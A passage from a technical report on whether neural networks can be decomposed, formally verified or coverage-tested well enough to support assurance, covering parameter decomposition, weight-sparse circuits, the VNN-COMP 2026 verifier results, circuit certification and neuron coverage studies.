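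Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and the network gives each concept its own pattern of activity: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A later unit can detect whether a text is about taxes by multiplying the two activities by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. This gives 1 for taxes and −0.5 for dogs or rain. If the unit turns negative numbers into zero, it responds only to taxes. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts without error, as long as only one occurs at a time. If dogs and taxes occur together, each registers at half strength.

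Neither neuron has a function that anyone could specify. The left neuron is active for all three concepts. If a tester switches off the right neuron, the activations for dogs don't change, but those for taxes and rain both become (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them.

### One module for each answer

Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, divided image classifiers by output class, without trying to work out what individual neurons do. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes becomes ten modules, each of which decides whether a picture belongs to one class.

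To make a module for cats, they run training pictures of cats through the trained network and remove the units that stay at zero for every picture. The remaining network tends to classify everything as a cat because it has lost the units that respond to other things, so they also run the same total number of pictures from the other classes and put back units that those pictures activate. With 200 classes and 1,000 pictures of the chosen one, this means five pictures from each of the other 199. Finally, they merge all the other outputs into a single "something else" output and remove units that serve only that output.

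To check the result, the researchers recombined the modules and classified each picture by majority vote among them. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, accuracy was on average 1.77 percentage points lower than the original network's, with losses between 0.1 and 6.7 points. The modules were large, with an average similarity to the whole network of 0.63, where 1 means identical.

Pan and Rajan want to use class modules to repair models. Google's photo app once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing that label and others such as "chimpanzee". With class modules, a developer could instead replace the faulty module with one from a model that does not make this mistake. In Pan and Rajan's experiments, swapping modules within one dataset worked well, but combining modules from different datasets lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

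Dividing a network by class is little help to a tester, because a class is not a step in the computation. The cat module contains everything between the pixels and the verdict, and it accepts every picture that the original network accepts. Dividing the insurer's program this way would produce one module for each possible premium. Each module would still take all four inputs, so a tester would face 100 million combinations per module. The division also does not produce a specification, because "decide whether this is a cat" is as hard to define precisely for one module as for the whole classifier.

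### Building a replacement that people can read

Ameisen and colleagues look for smaller steps. They start from superposition, the idea that a model packs many concepts into few neurons. If it does, a larger network with a separate unit for each concept, called a feature, might do the same work in a readable way. Researchers train a network of features, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the original model.

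A language model alternates between attention and blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the neuron blocks. Training penalised both errors and active features, so that only around a hundred features were active at any token. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

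They then replaced the neuron blocks in the 18-layer model with the transcoder. This replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original for 50 percent of the test prompts. They had picked prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, but the replacement model is still far from a substitute for the original.

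To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's. They measure its error at every step, add the missing amount back in, and copy the original's attention patterns. From this corrected version they draw an attribution graph, which traces how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. For example, given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the letters D, A and G. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

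The corrected version is built to match the original, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace where they came from. A better check is to push a feature up or down in the original model and compare the effect with the graph. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

Features often have a recognisable function, but they are parts of an imitation of the network, which has to be corrected differently for each prompt. Even after pruning, the graph for a single answer often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

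### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids the imitation by dividing the network's own weights. The weights of a layer form a matrix, or table of numbers, and any matrix is the sum of simpler ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each matrix W into pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how much of one pattern (v) is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern (u) to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

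A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore set four conditions in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The components must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should matter for any one input. Any selection that includes the components that matter for an input must reproduce the network's original output for that input. Each component should also be as simple as possible, since otherwise the entire network would count as one component.

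The condition about selections is the strictest, because the output must stay the same whichever combination of supposedly irrelevant components is removed. This prevents an analyst from calling two components irrelevant just because their effects cancel. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the answer. The condition also rules out inventing a separate component for every training example, built to give the right output for that example and ignored for all others. Such components would reproduce the network's answers perfectly on the training data without describing how the network works.

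There are too many combinations of subcomponents to test them all, so the method tests a sample. An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the unimportant subcomponents by varying amounts, runs the model and compares its output with the original. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates together until the outputs agree and as few subcomponents as possible count as important. The 2025 version chose the amounts at random and recovered the correct parts of toy models, which are small networks whose parts the researchers already knew. The 2026 version also searches for the combination that disrupts the output most, and trains for the outputs to agree in that case too.

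Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided 24 matrices, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205, about 2 percent, mattered at each token. To measure how much performance was lost, they ran the model with different subcomponents switched on, measured its loss, and found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss.

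| What stays switched on | Loss | Share of the original training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together do not quite equal the original weights, so the method keeps the difference as an extra component. With only the important subcomponents left, the model performs about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

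The search for damaging combinations gave a worse result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents makes the model worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be too much to ask, because a search can exploit noise in parts that otherwise hardly matter, and that it may be enough if the decomposition withstands the removals people would realistically try. That is reasonable for someone studying a model, but a tester who wants to skip testing combinations needs the decomposition to withstand all of them.

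One of their examples shows how a small circuit can mislead. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7 percent. Fourteen subcomponents are enough to predict the bracket when all the others are off, but that selection fails completely when the search can switch others partly on. A selection that withstood the search had 158 subcomponents. Removing that selection's attention outputs in one layer from the real model cut the bracket's probability to 1.5 percent. The same removal made no difference when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with all unimportant subcomponents off, so an analyst who relied on that test would have dismissed a step the real model depends on.

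Many subcomponents have a recognisable job. One responds to the word "it", and two others make the closing angled bracket, ">", more likely. Removing those two cut the probability of ">" from 54.7 to 4.6 percent, and some of the lost probability moved to other closing marks, as expected from their description. But people and language models wrote these descriptions after looking at examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not work out what some subcomponents do.

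Bushnaq and colleagues also altered the model by hand. In a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", they replaced the pattern it writes with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Boiten had objected that retraining a network to remove one error changes weights throughout it, whereas this edit changed one subcomponent of one matrix. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A small add-on trained in the ordinary way on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked an easy case.

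### Networks trained to have parts

Developers can train a network to form separate parts when ordinary training does not produce them. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MODA for training a network to form a module for each class. MODA adds three terms to the loss, which reward the network for activating the same units for pictures of the same class, different units for pictures of different classes, and few units for any one picture. The resulting classifiers were 0.2 points less accurate than ordinary ones on average and took 33 percent longer to train.

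GradSplitter, an earlier method that divides finished networks into class modules, almost matched the original accuracy on ten classes, but on a hundred it reached only 47.3 percent, compared with 78.2 percent for the undivided network. MODA's modules matched that 78.2 percent without retraining. With ten classes, a module of one network contained just 2.7 percent of that network's weights. On larger photographs from 100 classes, however, the modules of another network, ResNet18, kept the original accuracy because each contained 98 to 99 percent of the weights, and any two modules had nearly all of these weights in common.

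Replacing a module also affected the other classes. When Ngo and colleagues put better modules into poorly trained classifiers, accuracy on those classes rose by an average of 6.8 points. A replacement part with a proper interface would not have changed accuracy on the other classes, even for the better.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI looked for smaller parts. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. To remove a neuron, they froze it at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times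 smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing everything except the circuits preserved the models' performance on the tasks, and removing only the circuits destroyed it. Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes do on the rest of the training data, and found that only some have the same single job everywhere.

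Gao and colleagues found a fault by studying another circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A tester who treats the model as a black box might also have found the fault, but would have had no particular reason to try long lists.

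A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day to explain each circuit, and they could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models to match the leading models in ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in these models can be explained on their own, unlike in ordinary models, although one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

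Several projects in 2026 accepted coarser parts so that they could work with larger models. *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) built modules for six kinds of text, including legal, biomedical and code, into language models with up to 32 billion weights. The method divides the weights into small groups and computes how training on each kind of text would change each group. If the different kinds of text would change a group in the same direction, it goes mostly to a shared module. If one kind dominates, the group goes mostly to the module for that kind. The modules add up to the network exactly, and the method did not make the models worse. On standard benchmarks, the models beat the best competing method in nine of twelve comparisons.

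In the largest model, removing a module raised the loss on its own kind of text by 0.166 on average, and on other kinds by 0.006. The difference is clear, but a rise of 0.166 lowers the probability the model assigns to the right next token by only about 15 percent. Without the matching module, the 32-billion-weight model still had a lower average loss (1.64) than the intact 8-billion-weight model (1.73). Testing the legal module would therefore cover only a small part of the model's legal ability.

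Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed an interface, a layer of concepts, just before the output. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights, and its score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Guide Labs, the company that built it, first had to list more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The model's benchmark scores were within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Its concepts come closer to having specifications than any of the other parts, because each can be tested against labelled passages. But a trained program applied those labels, so they contain its mistakes. The concept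 layer also holds only 4 percent of the weights, and the other 96 percent, which determine which concepts apply, are as undivided as in any other model.

Developers can also train the parts separately from the start. *Mixture of Training* (2026) describes cutting a language model's stack of layers into blocks, training each block inside a fixed, already trained model, and joining the blocks afterwards. The fixed model is a common interface, so different teams could train different blocks at the same time, as Parnas wanted. But the correct output of each block still depends on what the fixed model learned, which nobody has written down.

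### How far this is from a deployed model

The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has about 24,000 times as many weights as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. More computing power alone would not close that gap, because even the small model's parts fail when someone looks for damaging combinations. CORTEX and Steerling-8B are close in size to models that companies use, but their parts are subjects and concepts, not the separate steps a model takes to get from a question to an answer. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds readable features into every layer with a modest loss in performance, but only as a proof of concept at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

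None of these projects produced a part with its own written specification and a test suite that someone could run on the part alone, with results that would still hold in the assembled model. The quotation-mark circuit comes closest. Its job can be described in one sentence, the right answer is always clear, and a program could generate unlimited test strings. But the same strings would test the whole model just as well, and passing them would not let the tester skip any other tests, because some of the circuit's nodes also do other work in the model.

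If a developer still offers a decomposition as evidence, an assessor should ask how much of the network it leaves unexplained, how the model behaves when parts are removed in the most damaging ways anyone could find, and whether the parts perform the same functions on data from the whole operating domain. After retraining, someone has to find the parts again.

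## Proving properties of a network or of its parts

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while a test shows what a network does on only one. A proof works even if the network has no modules, because a checkpoint is a fixed formula that can be analyzed mathematically as a whole. Programs called verifiers now find such proofs automatically for small and medium-sized networks. But they need a precise statement of the property to prove, and nobody has written one for most of what people want from a network.

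### How a verifier works

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines the verification problem with two sets, the inputs of interest and the outputs that must never occur. The verifier has to show that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second, or find a counterexample, which is an input that does. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

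Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and has two units that each compute max(0, x). The output is the first unit's value minus the second's, so it is always 0. Someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

The obvious method is to work out a range for each unit and combine the ranges. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to be useful. The output could reach 1 only if the first unit were 1 and the second were 0, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once. The two units are always equal, so the output is always 0, but the method misses this because it treats them separately.

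Cutting the input range into pieces helps a little. With 11 equal pieces, each unit varies by at most 1/11 within a piece, so the output stays within about 0.09 of zero and the proof succeeds. But at 11 pieces per input, a network with five inputs would need 11⁵ = 161,051 pieces, and a network that takes a small colour picture, with 3,072 inputs, would need 11³⁰⁷².

Good verifiers instead keep track of how each unit depends on x. Between 0 and 1 both units equal x exactly, so the difference is x − x = 0. It is harder if x can also be negative, because max(0, x) has a bend at zero. For x between −1 and 1, a verifier can enclose the bend between two straight lines:

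x/2 ≤ max(0, x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one shows that the output is at most 1/2, which is a tighter bound than 1 but still not tight enough to prove the property. So the verifier splits the problem at the bend. If x is negative, both units output 0; otherwise, both output x. The difference is 0 in both cases, which proves the property for every x between −1 and 1.

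The best current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds, stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split the problem and try again on each part. A network with 300 units to split could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. The method is practical only because good bounds usually settle a case long before the verifier has split every unit.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

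In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier, and tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks had 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. The researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

Verifiers now handle these networks routinely. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the time limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

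The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between kinds of network:

| Task | Weights | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
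| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small pictures, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers in the competition were tiny, but transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, x). The photograph classifier is about 1,800 times larger, but some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The problem setters also left out many easy problems, so the percentages do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a developer's own network.

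A verifier is a program and can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none; two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. But the designers of that set had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" could have scored just as well. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

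Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds nearly every sum, so the proof may not hold for it if an output lies very close to the forbidden set. The organisers handled this by using the same software to recompute every counterexample, which made borderline results repeatable but did not settle which answer was mathematically right.

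Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in Summers and Dinneen's experiment got about 90 percent of the test pictures right. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition, trained to be easier to verify, got 83.5 percent right, and for 66.0 percent a verifier could also prove that changing any of the colour values by up to 2/255 would not alter the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

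### Proving one network in pieces

Verifiers are also limited by GPU memory, which is growing more slowly than networks are, according to Duong, Shriver and colleagues. Their method, described in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, breaks the verification of one network into a sequence of smaller problems. The verifier proves that the first group of layers keeps its outputs within certain bounds, then assumes those bounds when it examines the next group. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the method refines them.

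This is compositional verification of a trained network, so it seems to contradict the claim that such verification is impossible. However, the right limits are hard to find. In the two-unit network, "each unit lies between 0 and 1" is true but does not help, while "the two units are equal" is enough to complete the proof. A person decided what each module in the insurer's program should pass on, whereas here a program searches for statements that happen to hold in one checkpoint and are enough to prove one property. These statements do not specify what the layers should do, and they may not hold after retraining or help prove a different property.

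### What nobody can state

Most of the image problems in the competition are about robustness. The verifier must determine whether changing the colour values of a correctly classified picture, each by no more than a small limit, can alter the network's answer. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a limit of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values can typically go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, which gives 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different pictures. Testing could not cover them all, but a verifier may settle the question within a minute or two.

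But all of those pictures look the same to a person. If the camera moves slightly sideways, the proof will almost certainly not cover the new picture. The proof also relies on a person having labelled the original picture correctly.

The requirement to recognise a pedestrian is different because, as with finding cancer in scans, nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer for every picture. If such a rule existed, there would be no need to train a detector. The closest problem in the competition uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The verifier must show that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the picture. This is useful, but a detector could have this property for every test picture and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

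Properties are much easier to write for networks whose inputs are physical quantities, because engineers knew the relevant rules before anyone trained a network. The aerospace company Collins submitted networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, together with rules such as the expected range of answers for given ranges of sensor readings. In another set of problems, the property is that a network's plan for a power grid respects the limits on each line and generator, within a tolerance.

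For pictures and text, researchers have tried to use a second network to describe more interesting sets of inputs. In one problem, an image generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on every image the generator can produce within certain limits. In another, about chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, a language model turns many rewordings of a question into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier on every point in a box around those lists. Both guarantees depend on how good the second network is, and nobody has specified how that network should behave. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, so some counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type.

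### Four circuits for one function

Researchers can also use a verifier on a circuit, a subset of a network's components that supposedly suffices for some behaviour. This is less useful when a behaviour has several circuits, as it often does, because a proof about one of them does not settle how the network works.

Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network of six units. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Anything combined with itself gives 0. The units compute, in order,

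x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂ ⊕ x₂

and the output combines all six with ⊕. The repeated terms cancel, so the output is simply x₂. Several smaller selections of units give the same output, and each illustrates a different meaning of "minimal":

| Units kept | Test of minimality |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | There is a unit whose removal breaks the circuit |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single unit breaks it |
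| 2, 4 | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it |
| 1 | No working circuit has fewer units |

The tests become stricter from top to bottom. Units 1, 2 and 3 pass the second test because removing any one of them spoils the result, but they fail the third because removing units 2 and 3 together does not. The first circuit also passes the second test. The last two circuits have no unit in common, yet both give a correct account for every input. In one, the network copies x₂, and in the other it mixes x₁ into x₂ and then removes x₁.

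In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several incompatible interpretations.

The toy network also shows that even perfect testing of the smallest circuit can miss a fault in the full network. If unit 2 develops a fault and always outputs 0, the circuit consisting of unit 1 still passes every test, but the full network now computes x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1.

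### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, with the rest of the network set to zero or to its average activity. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that provably match the network over a continuous region of inputs. They placed a copy of the circuit next to the full network, fed both the same input, and used a verifier to check whether their outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance. This setup is a large version of the two-unit network, and the verifier again has to track how both sides depend on the same input.

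Their search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the whole network. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on four small image tasks, and produced 100 circuits for each. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other three tasks.

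| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that matched the network on the samples failed to match it somewhere very close to those samples. The proved circuits all matched it there too, by construction, and were only slightly larger, with about one to three more components on average. The sampled search took less than a second.

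In a second experiment, the parts of the network outside the circuit could take any values they would have on inputs from a whole region, instead of being set to zeros or averages. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by the usual methods passed this check. All the proved circuits passed again, but a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes.

A proof of this kind lets a tester substitute the circuit for the network near the chosen pictures. It does not show that either is correct, because if the network misreads a traffic sign, a faithful circuit misreads it too.

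Removing one component at a time can also stop too early. If the two-unit network gains a third unit that passes x on, the output is max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x. Removing any one unit changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although the first two could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never spoils a working circuit, and they give conditions that guarantee this property. One is that any values the units can take on different inputs must also occur together on a single input. The two-unit network violates this condition because each unit can be 0 or 1, but both always have the same value.

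In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They study individual attention heads rather than comparing a circuit with the whole network. An attention head determines which earlier words matter for the current one, and they ask whether it keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Earlier researchers had described two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head behaved as described in all 60 and the other in 36.

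Zhang and colleagues then allowed every number in the input to change by up to 0.0005. The first head still had a guarantee for all 60 sentences, but the second had one for a single sentence, so the pair had a joint guarantee for only that sentence. When they allowed changes of up to 0.002, neither head had a guarantee for any sentence. A head without a guarantee may still behave correctly, because the bounds may be too loose. In a smaller model that the researchers checked, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 were only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so even the better head has no guarantee for a sentence with one word replaced.

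In the first layer, these guarantees follow from exact formulas. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a certification file should not present an estimate from samples as a proof.

### What worst-case hardness means

Finding small circuits is also hard in a mathematical sense. A method is called fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

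In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of network. They also proved that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Circuits that pass only the weakest test in the table above are much easier to find. A search that halves the candidates with each check needs about 20 checks for a network with a million components, though each check may still take a lot of computation because it can require a separate proof.

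Explaining a single decision by its inputs can also be computationally hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k yes-or-no features of an input can change a model's answer. This form of the robustness question is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are quick to check) for multilayer perceptrons, and fast to solve for decision trees and for networks without hidden layers. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that nearly determines a decision. Choosing all d inputs gives a set at most d times too large. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a substantially better factor.

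These worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast for every possible network, and they do so by building networks that encode difficult puzzles. The competition included 100 such networks, each built from a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them. This is consistent with the theorems, because NP-hard problems of moderate size are often solvable in practice. So is the drop in verification time for the ACAS Xu networks from days to seconds.

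Trained networks are not always easy to verify, however. In one test, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds, even though the networks had been trained to be verifiable. For one wide network, it failed on 14 percent of the questions. No theorem predicts which networks will be difficult, so a developer has to run the verifier to find out.

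If a developer says a property cannot be verified because the problem is NP-hard, an assessor should ask which verifier the developer ran on the deployed checkpoint, for how long, and on which inputs it failed.

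## Testing the whole model, and testing it again after a change

People cannot state most of what they want from a model precisely enough to prove that the model does it, so the main evidence comes from running the whole checkpoint on test cases and judging the answers. A tester has to choose the cases, decide how many are enough, and test again when the developer changes the model.

### One picture runs all the code

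Testers of ordinary software use coverage to find what they have missed. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Full decision coverage also requires every yes-or-no decision to come out both ways. Suppose the insurer's program doubles the premium if the driver is under 25. One test with a 20-year-old driver runs every statement, but decision coverage stays at half until someone also tests a driver aged 25 or over. Full coverage does not show that a program is right, since a statement can work for one value and fail for another.

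The program that runs a neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input. It contains few decisions, such as whether a unit's sum is negative, and almost any picture produces both outcomes of each decision somewhere in the network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly picked input reached 100 percent code coverage for most of the networks they tested. Code coverage does not measure the weights, which are what make one network better than another.

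Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The random input that ran all the code activated less than 10 percent of the neurons. Nothing about the network determines which threshold is right, yet the choice changes the result. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) show this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* with a network of six neurons. The same test activates four of them at a threshold of 0, which is 67 percent coverage, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, which is 17 percent.

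DeepXplore also generates tests. It takes an unlabelled picture and several networks trained for the same task, and changes the picture step by step until one network's output differs from the others'. At the same time it tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. If the outputs differ, at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to supply the right answer, but the tool cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. One steering network correctly turned left for a picture but turned right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker version of it. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, at about one a second on a laptop.

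### Does neuron coverage find faults?

DeepXplore searched for disagreement and coverage together, so its success does not show that coverage helped. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the success probably came from the search for errors. They found adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, so a search for errors is likely to succeed in whichever part of that space coverage directs it to.

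Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took two standard algorithms that make small changes to an input until a network gets it wrong, and added a reward for activating more neurons. They used these to build 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks, and calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a good suite.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
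|---|---|---|
| It finds errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Its pictures look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| It leads to varied outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising neuron coverage usually made the test suites worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making it the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. They add that code coverage in ordinary software may not correlate with finding defects either.

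More elaborate measures have not done much better. Standards for the most critical aircraft software require tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a version of this requirement for neural networks on 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial pictures in a set was −0.54, so sets with more errors to find tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that several measures were also poor indicators of how many faults a test set revealed.

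Some coverage measures lack basic properties that coverage should have. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum, so that testers know when to stop. They examined NLC, a leading measure that adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed skipping any test that lowers the total, but this makes the result depend on the order. A tester who starts with 5 and −5 keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5, while one who starts with 10 and −10 skips the other two and ends at 100. In experiments, changing only the order lowered NLC by up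 to 10.42 percent.

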